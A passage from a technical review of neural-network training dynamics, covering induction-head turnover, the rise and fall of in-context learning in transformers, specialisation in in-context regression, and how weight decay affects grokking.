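Xu concludes that the models keep the ability while changing the heads that carry it out. The accuracy figures make this a little less certain. Removing a few heads at formation lowered Pythia's and OLMoE's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so both must have completed more than 10 per cent of the pairs correctly at that stage, but their final accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent. The models may have become less likely to copy from a single repetition among random tokens, which ordinary text rarely contains. The better evidence that they kept the ability is that every model still had heads with a strong induction pattern at the end, and that removing these heads from Pythia and OLMoE lowered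 accuracy.

If the ability did last, a change of heads isn't by itself a change of latent model, because different weights can run the same latent model. In the Markov-chain task, the network stopped tracking how common each symbol was and started tracking which symbols followed each one, so both its variables and its predictions changed. By contrast, when Pythia's copying moves from one head to another, the model still looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If the two heads do this equally well, the move doesn't lower the loss either, so a better predictor hasn't replaced a worse one.

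OLMoE is harder to classify. In the circuit that Olsson and colleagues described, the second head finds the match without a separate head to detect duplicates. Yet removing a head that had only ever detected duplicates lowered OLMoE's performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu treats duplicate detection as one step of the induction circuit. OLMoE may instead have come to rely partly on a different method, which first finds the earlier occurrence and then moves one position forward. That would change the latent model with almost no change in behaviour, and removing heads one at a time can't distinguish it from a rearrangement of the old circuit.

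The turnover also complicates the kind of halfway inspection that Hebbar and Hubinger imagined. Someone who identified OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens and then monitored only those two would have seen the pattern disappear from both, but would have missed its appearance in other heads.

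## When a working solution is displaced: the rise and fall of in-context learning

When induction heads form in a language model, the existing predictors still leave a lot of error to remove. An early solution that already does everything the task requires is a harder test of the replacement view. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test. Its transformers learned to answer from examples in the prompt, which was enough to get every training question right, and then slowly lost that ability.

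### A task with two solutions

The data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character also kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore find a matching drawing in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or remember the label of every character, which is in-weights learning.

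Singh, Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so remembered labels were useless and guessing would score 50 per cent. To test in-weights learning, they used sequences in which none of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth.

Earlier research with the same data had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy reached its peak. Singh, Chan and colleagues ran most of their networks for 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. Network depth had no consistent effect on this pattern. When they replaced the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, the same pattern appeared in every run where in-context learning developed.

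The paper plots the fall in training loss but doesn't give its size. Accuracy on the training sequences was already 100 per cent, so the loss must have fallen because the network assigned higher probabilities to the correct labels. In an invented example, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the loss from 0.0010 to 0.0001 nats without changing the network's answer.

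In-context learning may produce less confident predictions because its matching is imperfect, since an attention head never gives exactly zero weight to the wrong positions. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that this leaves a small error that remembering the labels can avoid, but they didn't test the idea.

The networks also weren't overfitting in the usual sense. A run of 50 million steps used 1.6 billion sequences out of more than 10²⁷ possible ones, so sequences almost never repeated. But each of the 32,000 drawings in the main experiment appeared about 450,000 times, which gave the network many chances to learn its label. The late solution should therefore predict better on new sequences of the same kind. It does worse only when the labels change. The late solution is less general than the early one, the reverse of what happens in grokking. This case is therefore closer to Wentworth's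 worry that training replaces a model people want with one that fits the labels slightly better.

### What delayed or stopped the decline

Adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss slowed the decline in in-context accuracy. Larger penalties stopped the decline, at least for the length of the runs, and in-weights learning appeared and then faded instead. Singh, Chan and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights. With penalty strengths above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed, which they attribute to the penalty being too strong.

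Penalising large weights only in the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but penalising them only in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reduced it. So did penalising only the part of the network that encodes the drawings. Other researchers have found that feed-forward layers store factual associations, so the penalty probably worked by raising the loss of solutions that rely on remembered labels. This fits the compromise view well, because a tiny gain in prediction displaced the early solution when large weights carried no penalty, but not when they carried a moderate one.

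The data also affected the speed of the decline. Two datasets each had 256,000 drawings, but the one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each produced a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. With more characters, each one comes up less often, so the network has fewer chances to learn its label. Making some characters much more common than others delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but when the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

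### A winner that still uses the context

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence had only two labelled drawings followed by one to label, and one of the first two always showed the same character as the third. The network was small enough for them to work out what replaced in-context learning.

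Suppose character X has the label 24 throughout training and character Y has the label 25. A test sequence swaps the labels, pairing X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then predict the label of X. If it copies from the context, it outputs 25. The network did this early in training, but by the end it output 24.

That looks like in-weights learning, but the final network almost never named a character correctly when the right label was missing from the sequence. Its accuracy was 0.08 per cent, even after a run 16 times as long as the main one. When the right label was present but next to the wrong drawing, the network chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time. So it used the context to narrow down the possible labels, and its weights to choose between them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

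The two strategies share the second layer of their circuit. In-context learning here uses an induction circuit, in which the first-layer heads copy each drawing into the position of the label after it. In the hybrid strategy, those heads attend to the label itself. The researchers believe the heads turn the label into something like a typical drawing of its character, though they couldn't verify this directly. The second layer can then match the new drawing to a label and copy that label to the output.

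To check that only the first layer was changing, they took copies of the network from different points in training and gave each one the second layer from the end of training. Copies taken after an initial plateau behaved almost exactly like the originals. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the change of strategy stopped. The network had therefore kept the second layer of its early solution and repurposed the first.

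### How the late solution helps the early one

The hybrid strategy can develop without in-context learning. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the preceding drawing, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy still developed at about the usual speed.

The hybrid strategy helps in-context learning develop. The researchers trained a network on sequences with reshuffled labels, where only in-context learning works, and it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished with the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. That layer might have kept some trace of an earlier period of in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with a second layer from a network trained only on sequences that required the hybrid strategy. This also worked, but only if the layer was taken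 between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

In-context learning thus appears early partly because the network is already building something that the slower, hybrid strategy needs. If the hybrid strategy is complete before in-context learning starts, in-context learning doesn't appear. In the Markov-chain task, by contrast, the easy solution seemed to delay the better one.

### A minimal model of the competition

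Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reduced these interactions to a model with four vectors. Training adjusts a, b, c and d to minimise

L = (||a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c||² + μ) × ||d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c||² + ρ||a⊗d||².

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The first factor is the error of in-context learning and the second is the error of the hybrid strategy. Both depend on b and c, which correspond to the shared second layer, while a and d correspond to the two uses of the first layer. The loss multiplies the two errors, so improving either strategy lowers it. The constant μ is the error that remains when in-context learning is perfect, and ρ sets the penalty for using the first layer in both ways at once.

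In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made the hybrid strategy slower to learn. When μ and ρ were both 0.1, a typically grew first, then fell back to zero as d developed. From some random starts, training never left the initial plateau. When μ was zero, a stayed nonzero.

A simpler version gives an idea of how large μ has to be. Hold b and c at their targets, and replace a and d with single numbers whose targets are 1. The loss becomes

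L = ((1 − a)² + μ)(1 − d)² + ρa²d².

Pure in-context learning (a = 1, d = 0) has a loss of μ, while the pure hybrid strategy (a = 0, d = 1) has a loss of zero. At pure in-context learning, the slope of the loss in the direction of d is −2μ, so training always begins to build the hybrid strategy if μ is above zero. With μ and ρ at 0.1, the loss then decreases along the whole path to the hybrid strategy.

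If μ is 0.05 instead, exact gradient descent stops at about a = 0.97 and d = 0.35, where the loss is 0.033 and every small step raises it. The network still relies mostly on in-context learning, even though a solution with zero loss exists. For ρ = 0.1, the crossover is at about μ = 0.076. This threshold may not carry over to the full model, where b and c can also change, but it illustrates how competition for the same parts can keep a network in an early solution when a slightly better one exists, even without weight decay.

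### Removing the advantage of the late solution

The simulation with μ at zero suggested an experiment. Two drawings of the same character differ, so matching one to another is harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues removed this difficulty by including in the context an exact copy of the drawing to be labelled. Each character still had 20 drawings and a fixed label, so the hybrid strategy remained available.

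In-context learning now persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like those in the 2023 experiments, though that evidence is weaker because the comparison run still had some in-context learning. These results are good evidence that a difference in loss drives the displacement, since the early solution lasted once the late one no longer had a clear advantage.

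The results are less clear-cut in small networks that have feed-forward layers. With 12,800 characters and only five drawings of each, in-context learning faded and then came back, so a decline in an ability isn't always permanent. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues therefore restricted their main analysis to attention-only networks.

### From ridge regression to the training tasks

In the drawing task, researchers have to infer how complex each strategy is. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which they could write down the two competing predictors exactly and estimate the complexity of the networks that approximate them.

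Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of an input x and an output y. The output was t · x plus random noise, where t is a list of eight numbers called the task. Each sequence's task came from a fixed set of M tasks. The network had to predict each output from the pairs before it, without seeing t.

One way to do this is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the pairs alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

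Here X contains the earlier inputs, Y contains the earlier outputs, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works equally well on tasks outside the training set, as long as they come from the same bell-curve distribution.

The other predictor is a weighted average of the M training tasks. It gives task t_m a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y_j − t_m · x_j)²/(2σ²)),

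so tasks that fit the earlier pairs count for most. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training distribution, but on a new task this one still answers with a blend of old ones.

The advantage of specialising shrinks as the number of training tasks, M, grows. For the first output in a sequence, with no earlier pairs to learn from, ridge regression predicts zero, while the specialised predictor uses the average training task. Using the average lowers the expected squared error, which is roughly 8, by about 8/M. The calculated gain is 0.5 for 16 tasks, 0.06 for 128 and 0.0002 for 32,768.

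Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, using fresh sequences and no weight decay.

| Number of training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | straight to the specialised predictor |
| 6 and 8 | a slight turn towards ridge regression, then specialised |
| 16 to 128 | close to ridge regression, then specialised |
| 182 and 256 | finished between the two |
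| 362 or more | close to ridge regression until the end |

In the middle range, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose. It was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. The training objective favoured specialisation throughout, so these networks first learned a more general solution and then replaced it with one that had lower training loss.

### Whether the measured complexity fits

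Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula. If the formula describes training, the specialised solution should have the lower loss and, in the middle range of M, the higher learning coefficient.

Their measurements of finished networks mostly agree. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors narrowed as M grew, and the networks' losses were close to those of the predictors they resembled. The estimated learning coefficient of the specialised networks rose with M and overtook that of the ridge-like networks at around the value of M where the detour through ridge regression began. It then levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest those networks may have approximated the specialised predictor incompletely.

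Measurements during training only partly support the trade-off account. For some of the smaller values of M in the middle range, the learning coefficient jumped at about the time the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For the larger values, the jump was weaker or absent. The coefficient also fell late in training in all the networks, including one with an unlimited supply of tasks, which had nothing to specialise to. This general fall could have hidden a rise caused by specialisation. The trade-off account is therefore right more often about the ranking of the finished solutions than about the course of training.

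The networks with 362 or more tasks are a bigger problem for the formula. It predicts that specialising wins with enough data, however small its advantage, yet these networks stayed near ridge regression. Weight decay can't be the reason, because they were trained without it. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the networks were too small to store so many tasks, and found that smaller networks did stop specialising at slightly lower values of M. They also consider that training was too short, that networks lose their capacity to change late in training, and that gradient descent doesn't follow the formula, but they reach no firm conclusion. The early solution outlasted a slightly better predictor, at least for the length of the run, but it isn't clear that the network could have represented the better one.

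### Predicting when the strategy changes

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into numerical predictions. They treated a network's output as a mixture of a general predictor and a specialised one, and modelled the log odds in favour of the specialised one as

γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 · (K_S^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the specialised predictor's loss is than the general predictor's. K_S and K_G are the complexities of the specialised and general predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and measuring the size of the result. The specialised predictor must store every training task, so K_S grows with the number of tasks. The complexity term is fixed for a given set of tasks, while the loss term grows with training,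 so the network starts out general and specialises later.

They fitted α, β and γ to the predictions of trained transformers, then tested the formula on other combinations of training length and number of tasks. They did this for linear regression, a classification task, and a task of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs for regression, and did about as well on the other two tasks by different measures of fit.

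Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N\* = (log 2 · (K_S^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL. The ratio in brackets is then four times as large, and the switch takes 16 times as long. In the urn task, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

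Unlike the free-energy formula, this formula links training steps to the weight of the evidence. But α, β and γ are fitted values, and the formula uses the complexity of a computer program, not of a circuit in a transformer. The close fit is good evidence that a trade-off between a growing benefit and a fixed penalty describes these networks' behaviour, but weaker evidence about what inside the network creates the penalty.

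Wurgaft and colleagues also report that, with many tasks, networks kept moving slowly towards the specialised predictor while their behaviour was still mostly general. This suggests a slow plateau and supports the idea that Carroll and colleagues' networks needed more training. But when the two predictors give almost the same answers, N\* can become too large for any practical run to reach.

Wider feed-forward layers made networks specialise more readily, whereas in the drawing task wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers that seem to store associations, while Singh, Chan and colleagues widened the vectors that all parts of the network share, which may have reduced competition between the two strategies. A larger network can therefore be more or less likely to keep an early solution, depending on which part is larger.

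### Whether the general solution disappears

In these accounts, the early and late solutions compete. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in linear regression the early solution is an unfinished version of the late one. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so can't develop new circuits during training.

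The specialised predictor is a function of the pairs in the sequence that can be split into polynomial terms of increasing degree. Kernel regression learns the low-degree terms from relatively few samples but needs many more to learn the high-degree ones. Together, the terms up to degree three roughly match ridge regression. As the number of samples grows, kernel regression therefore first learns the average training task, then something like ridge regression, and finally the terms that pull its answers towards the nearest training task. Its error on new tasks falls and then rises, without any competition between circuits.

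Turnbull and Simon's simulations used up to 50,000 samples, and their curves beyond that are theoretical predictions. They also tested the idea in transformers by changing the training tasks so that the higher-degree terms had less to fit, while keeping the number of tasks the same. This substantially delayed memorisation. How long the general solution lasts therefore depends on both the number of tasks and how closely they resemble a smooth bell-curve distribution.

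On this account, training adds corrections to the early solution, as it adds components in a linear network, and these corrections ruin its performance on new tasks. If so, removing them should restore some of that performance. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports such a result in a three-block transformer that had learned in-context regression and then lost much of that ability. The study removed the components of the weights that seemed to hold memorised tasks, which had little effect on the network's predictions overall. This closed roughly half the gap to the network's best earlier performance on new tasks.

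So at least part of the general ability had survived in that network. In Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' attention-only network, by contrast, the first-layer heads had changed their function, so less of the old strategy was left to recover.

### Replications and language models

Other small transformers show similar patterns. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduces the rise and slow decline of in-context learning in a task with five classes and 30 labelled points per sequence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on a fixed set of Markov chains. Early in training, most of them behaved like a general predictor that counts symbols. Those trained on few chains later memorised them, while those trained on enough chains moved instead to a general method that uses pairs of symbols.

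These tasks are all artificial, and Singh, Chan and colleagues call the lack of experiments on large language models perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggest that natural language may delay the decline because most of its many words are rare. Once induction heads had formed, Olsson and colleagues' language models kept predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones by a steady margin, but those runs may have been too short to show a slow decline.

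In-context learning should also be more likely to persist in language than in the drawing task, because a new document can introduce a name, definition or variable that appeared nowhere in the training data, so that only the context contains the answer. In the drawing task, the label of an Omniglot character never changed, so the network could eventually store it in its weights. A language model would be more likely to stop relying on the context for facts that are the same in almost every document. Its average score for in-context learning could stay level during this change, so detecting it would require prompts that contradict what the model has memorised, like the swapped labels in the drawing task.

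## Whether weight decay is needed

In the drawing task, a penalty on large weights favored the early solution. In the addition network, weight decay seems to have favored the late one, since the rotation rule didn't form without it. Yet Power and colleagues' division network and Kumar and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 both grokked without weight decay. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which solution needs larger weights. Weight decay tends to help a late solution that needs smaller weights than the early one, and to hinder one that needs larger weights.

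### Moving among solutions that fit equally well

Weight decay may drive late transitions by changing the weights after a network has fitted its training data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir analysed this process for small λ in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which Leon (2026) summarises in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. At first the gradient of the training loss is much stronger than the pull of weight decay, so the network fits the data almost as if there were no decay. Once the loss is close to zero, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and weight decay becomes the main source of change.

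For gradient descent with very small steps,

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw.

If weight decay pushes the network off the set of settings with zero loss, the loss gradient pushes it back. Only the part of the decay that points along the set has a lasting effect, so

dw/dt ≈ −λP(w)w,

where P(w) keeps the directions that leave the training loss at zero. The network therefore slides towards smaller weights while still fitting every example. When λ is small, halving it doubles the time this takes but hardly changes the path.

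An invented example shows how this can change predictions on new data. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The training loss then fixes w₁ at, say, 1, but doesn't depend on w₂. If w₂ starts at 3, it stays there without weight decay, and the model outputs 4 for the new input (1, 1). Weight decay shrinks w₂ in proportion to e^(−λt), so the output falls towards 1. With λ = 0.001, w₂ takes about 4,600 units of time to fall from 3 to 0.03.

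If the correct answer for the new input is 1, this looks like grokking. If the correct answer is 4, the same process makes a perfect prediction worse, much as in Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking experiment. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proves a general version of this result for models that are linear in their weights. The loss on new data approaches its final value at a rate that depends on weight decay, but it can either fall or rise toward that value. Smaller weights improve predictions only if they suit the task.

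### How fast the clock runs

Kim also calculated how long the slide takes when training uses momentum. Let v be the step and β the fraction of it carried over into the next one. If the penalty is part of the loss, then in a direction that the training data ignore,

v_new = βv − ηλw and w_new = w + v_new.

Because w changes slowly, v settles at about −ηλw/(1 − β). Each step therefore shrinks w by a fraction ηλ/(1 − β), and the time needed to shrink it from w₀ to a small value δ is about

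((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · log(w₀/δ).

If the optimiser shrinks the weights separately from the momentum step, the decay doesn't build up in this way, and the factor in front becomes 1/(ηλ). With β = 0.9, the wait is then ten times as long at the same λ. AdamW shrinks the weights separately, so 1/(ηλ) is the better guide for most grokking experiments. However, Kim's theorems don't cover optimisers that rescale each weight's step.

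To test the formula on a network that learns features, Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, starting from weights five times their usual size. The network fitted its 158 training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90 per cent accuracy on the remaining pairs after about 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. The runs that reached 90 per cent accuracy took a time almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

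The formula was less accurate for the changes inside the network. Kim measured the directions that the training data ignored at step 2,000 and tracked the weights' components along them. These components shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell, probably because the network was still learning features and the ignored directions kept changing. Weight decay seems to have controlled the speed of a change that was more complicated than movement along fixed directions. All the runs used the same starting weights and training pairs, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with different ones.

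### Too little, enough and too much

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied λ over a much wider range. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97 on half of all pairs, using AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random starts for each λ. The last column below is a rough calculation from the adjusted times they report.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | Steps between fitting and grokking |
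|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

In the middle range, λ multiplied by the delay stays between about 1,000 and 1,300, so the delay is close to inversely proportional to λ. This is strong evidence that weight decay controls how long the delay lasts in these networks.

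The zeros at the top of the table are much weaker evidence that grokking needs a minimum amount of weight decay, because these networks may have needed more training. If the same proportion held at λ = 0.01, the delay would be about 120,000 steps, and at 0.001 more than a million. The paper reports no grokking within 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, the sum of squared weights fell from 14,686 to 11,877 over those 15,000 steps, roughly the drop that the shrinkage rate in the successful runs would predict.

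Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimates a threshold of about 0.016 for four-layer transformers on a similar task, based on 210 runs. This threshold, too, depends partly on the length of the runs, and Verma derives a version of it by finding the λ that would produce grokking within a fixed training time. Verma also found thresholds of about 0.014 to 0.051 in three kinds of network without attention.

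The upper limit on weight decay is more likely to be real. In AdamW, the gradient part of a step changes a weight by at most roughly η, while the decay part changes it by ηλ|w|. The two balance when |w| is about 1/λ, so λ = 5 holds most weights below about 0.2. Truong and colleagues' networks never fitted the training pairs at that strength. At λ = 2.0 they did, but their weights were then no larger than those of a typical final solution, so weight decay had little left to remove.

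However, this upper limit varies a lot, and a strength that prevents a transition in one network can be close to ideal in another. Verma's transformers grokked fastest at λ = 2.0, after an average of 83 passes through the data (roughly 800 steps), and broke down only at λ = 10, where all the attention heads had the same pattern. Both papers used AdamW with the same learning rate and modulus, so the difference must come from the networks or from other details of training.

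The effect of a given λ also depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent at λ = 1 failed in all five of Truong and colleagues' runs because the weights shrank almost to zero before the network learned anything. Plain gradient descent takes small gradient steps when the gradient is small, whereas AdamW does not. The failure therefore suggests that λ = 1 is too strong for plain gradient descent at that learning rate. It doesn't show that networks need AdamW to grok, and Kim's networks grokked with ordinary momentum and a λ thousands of times smaller.

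Grokking didn't always last. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 passes with weight decay strengths (λ) from 0.1 to 2.0, and four of them later lost the accuracy they had gained. Whether a network lost accuracy depended on its random start and showed no clear trend with λ.

### What the delay law leaves out

Truong and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the delay,

(1/γ) log(V_fit/V_late),

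where V_fit is the sum of squared weights when the network has just fitted the data, V_late is the sum after it has grokked, and γ is the rate at which the sum shrinks. The formula resembles the one that Lyu and colleagues derived for networks that start with large weights. In 60 runs with identical settings, its predictions were off by an average of 35 per cent, and nearly all of them were too long.

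When weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ per step, the sum of their squares shrinks by about 2ηλ. Here ηλ was 0.001, so weight decay alone would have shrunk the sum by about 0.002 per step, but the measured rate γ was 0.0014. The sum was therefore falling more slowly than under weight decay alone, although the paper concludes that AdamW speeds up the shrinking. The training loss was probably still counteracting the decay of some weights, as expected if the network needs them for its predictions.

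The formula also fails to explain the effect of the learning rate. In the experiment, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average step at which grokking occurred from 1,760 to 100,350, a factor of 57. If only the product ηλ mattered, the factor would be ten. The time to grok may depend as much on how fast the gradient builds the rule as on how fast weight decay removes the memorised answers. Truong and colleagues suggest instead that the weights may start from a different size when the learning rate is low.

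Their boldest claim is that, under weight decay, a network can grok only if its weights shrink. To support this, they trained small networks on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of a few hidden inputs are on. The weights grew during training, and the networks did not grok, since they learned the rule no later than they fitted the data. This agrees with the claim. However, the proof assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero once the network has fitted the data, which may not hold because a network that gets nearly every training example right can still have a considerable loss.

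### Rounding errors that stop training

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) challenges the evidence for weight decay by arguing that networks without it can fail for a numerical reason.

The softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. If the correct answer's score is g points higher than that of its only rival, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. Once g exceeds about 17, e^(−g) is so small that adding it to 1 changes nothing, and the computed probability is exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's score, which would be tiny but nonzero in exact arithmetic.

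Prieto and colleagues found that once a network has fitted its data, the gradient mostly scales up the network's scores without changing any answer. This delays generalisation and eventually leads to rounding errors that halt learning. When they replaced the softmax with a function that avoids these errors, networks grokked without regularisation. Removing the scaling part of the gradient made networks generalise quickly.

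Weight decay also keeps scores from growing indefinitely. So if a network groks with weight decay and fails to without it, weight decay may have made the rule preferable to memorised answers, or it may just have kept the gradient from disappearing. A run without weight decay can distinguish between these explanations only if it uses precise enough arithmetic and lasts long enough.

Changes to the network can also remove the need for weight decay. Verma cites work by Yıldırım (2026) in which transformers forced to use uniform attention avoided the grokking delay without weight decay. Verma therefore treats weight decay as controlling when standard transformers grok, and does not claim that generalisation requires it.

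### One weak signal among many noisy ones

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) exactly solved a model with squared error, no softmax and no rounding effects. It needs no weight decay to undergo a transition, and it is simple enough to show how weight decay can prevent one.

Each example has a label y of 1 or −1. One input, the true feature, equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but ε is small. The other d inputs, z, are random noise unrelated to the label. The model's output is

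f = uv · εy + w · z,

where u and v are two weights that multiply the true feature and w contains one weight for each noise feature. Let θ = εuv, so that the output is θy + w · z. The ideal model has θ = 1 and w = 0.

With 400 examples and 360 noise features, a model can use chance correlations between the noise and the labels to fit most of the training data. On average, this removes a fraction d/n of the squared error, where n is the number of examples, and leaves a fraction

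q ≈ 1 − d/n = 0.1.

The noise weights learn this quickly, because their inputs are large. Training accuracy can reach about 99.9 per cent while accuracy on new examples is still close to 50 per cent. The true feature develops much more slowly because ε is small and because u and v each get a gradient proportional to the other. If they start equal, then after the noise weights have settled,

dθ/dt = 2θ(εq(1 − θ) − λ).

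Without weight decay (λ = 0), θ grows along an S-shaped curve until it reaches 1. As it grows, less error remains for the noise weights to fit, so they shrink towards zero and the model groks. The tenth of the squared error that the noise weights couldn't remove drives this change, and it is easy to overlook from training accuracy alone.

With weight decay, θ ends at

max(0, 1 − λ/(εq)).

For a signal strength of ε = 0.01 and a fraction q of about 0.1, the threshold εq is about 0.001. If the weight decay λ is at or above this threshold, the model never learns the true feature, however long it trains. The threshold typically varies by about 20 per cent because q depends on chance correlations in the dataset. Linear networks have a similar threshold, where weight decay suppresses any component weaker than λ.

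Good predictions require decay much weaker than this threshold. The noise weights have a size of about 3(1 − θ) here, and accuracy on new examples depends on θ divided by that size. To get 95 per cent right, θ has to reach 0.83, which requires λ below about 0.00017. The following values come from Gning and Dohmatob's formulas, with θ starting at 0.01.

| λ | Final θ | Final accuracy on new examples | Time to reach 95 per cent |
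|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 3,900 |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 | 91% | never |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 63% | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 50% | never |

Weight decay only ever slows this transition down. Gning and Dohmatob's simulations with the same numbers of examples and features agreed with the theory. Models reached the 95 per cent target without weight decay and with weak decay, but not with λ = 0.001. When ε was ten times as large, they reached it at every weight decay strength tried. In the addition experiments, by contrast, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 made grokking several times faster.

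The reason is that using the true feature fully takes much larger weights. It requires u² + v² to be 2/ε, or 200, while the solution based on noise needs squared weights of only about 9. With enough weight decay, the penalty on the larger weights outweighs the benefit of better predictions. This is a clear example of the compromise view, because Gning and Dohmatob prove that the regularised loss has only one minimum in terms of θ and w. A model that doesn't use the true feature is therefore at the best solution for that loss, not stuck at a worse one.

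The model is also an exception to Truong and colleagues' claim that grokking under weight decay requires shrinking weights. With λ = 0.0001, the sum of squared weights rises from about 9 to about 180 while accuracy on new examples climbs to 99.9 per cent. Their proof doesn't apply here because the training loss still has a gradient.

If the noise features outnumber the examples, the model can use them to fit every label exactly, leaving no error to make θ grow. Accuracy on new examples then ends at 50 per cent in the weak-signal limit that Gning and Dohmatob study. The model is also given its true feature, whereas the addition network had to build its rotations from arbitrary symbols. The theory doesn't cover how weight decay affects building features in this way.

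### Cause, accelerator or obstacle

Weight decay comes closest to causing a transition when the early solution already fits the training data almost perfectly and the late one needs smaller weights. Modular addition with cross-entropy is the standard example. Even there, exact arithmetic may leave enough of a gradient for the network to change without weight decay, in which case decay shortens a very long wait to a manageable one. Manir and Rupa (2026), as summarised by Leon, compared several architectures on modular addition and found the same two failures as Truong and colleagues. Networks with too little decay kept their memorised answers, and those with too much couldn't form the representation they needed.

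When the early solution leaves a substantial training error, that error can drive the change by itself, as it does in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers also moved from ridge regression to the specialised predictor without weight decay. In such cases, weight decay hinders the change if the late solution needs larger weights. The drawing task seems to fit this pattern too.

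### What weight decay does in language models

A language model trained on fresh text never gets close to zero loss, so the loss gradient keeps changing its weights even without weight decay. We therefore have little reason to think that language models need weight decay to replace their first predictors.

It may matter more for what happens to those predictors afterwards. If u_j is the rescaled gradient at step j, AdamW's update gives the weights after k steps as

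w_k = (1 − ηλ)^k w_0 − η Σ (1 − ηλ)^(k−j) u_j.

With weight decay, the weights are an exponential moving average of past updates, so older updates count for less. Verma notes that Wang and Aitchison (2024) used this description to work out how λ should change with model and dataset size. With λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an update loses 63 per cent of its effect after about 33,000 steps and 99 per cent after about 150,000. A circuit that no longer helps prediction would fade at that rate, but one that still helps, such as stored word-pair statistics, would keep receiving updates that maintain it.

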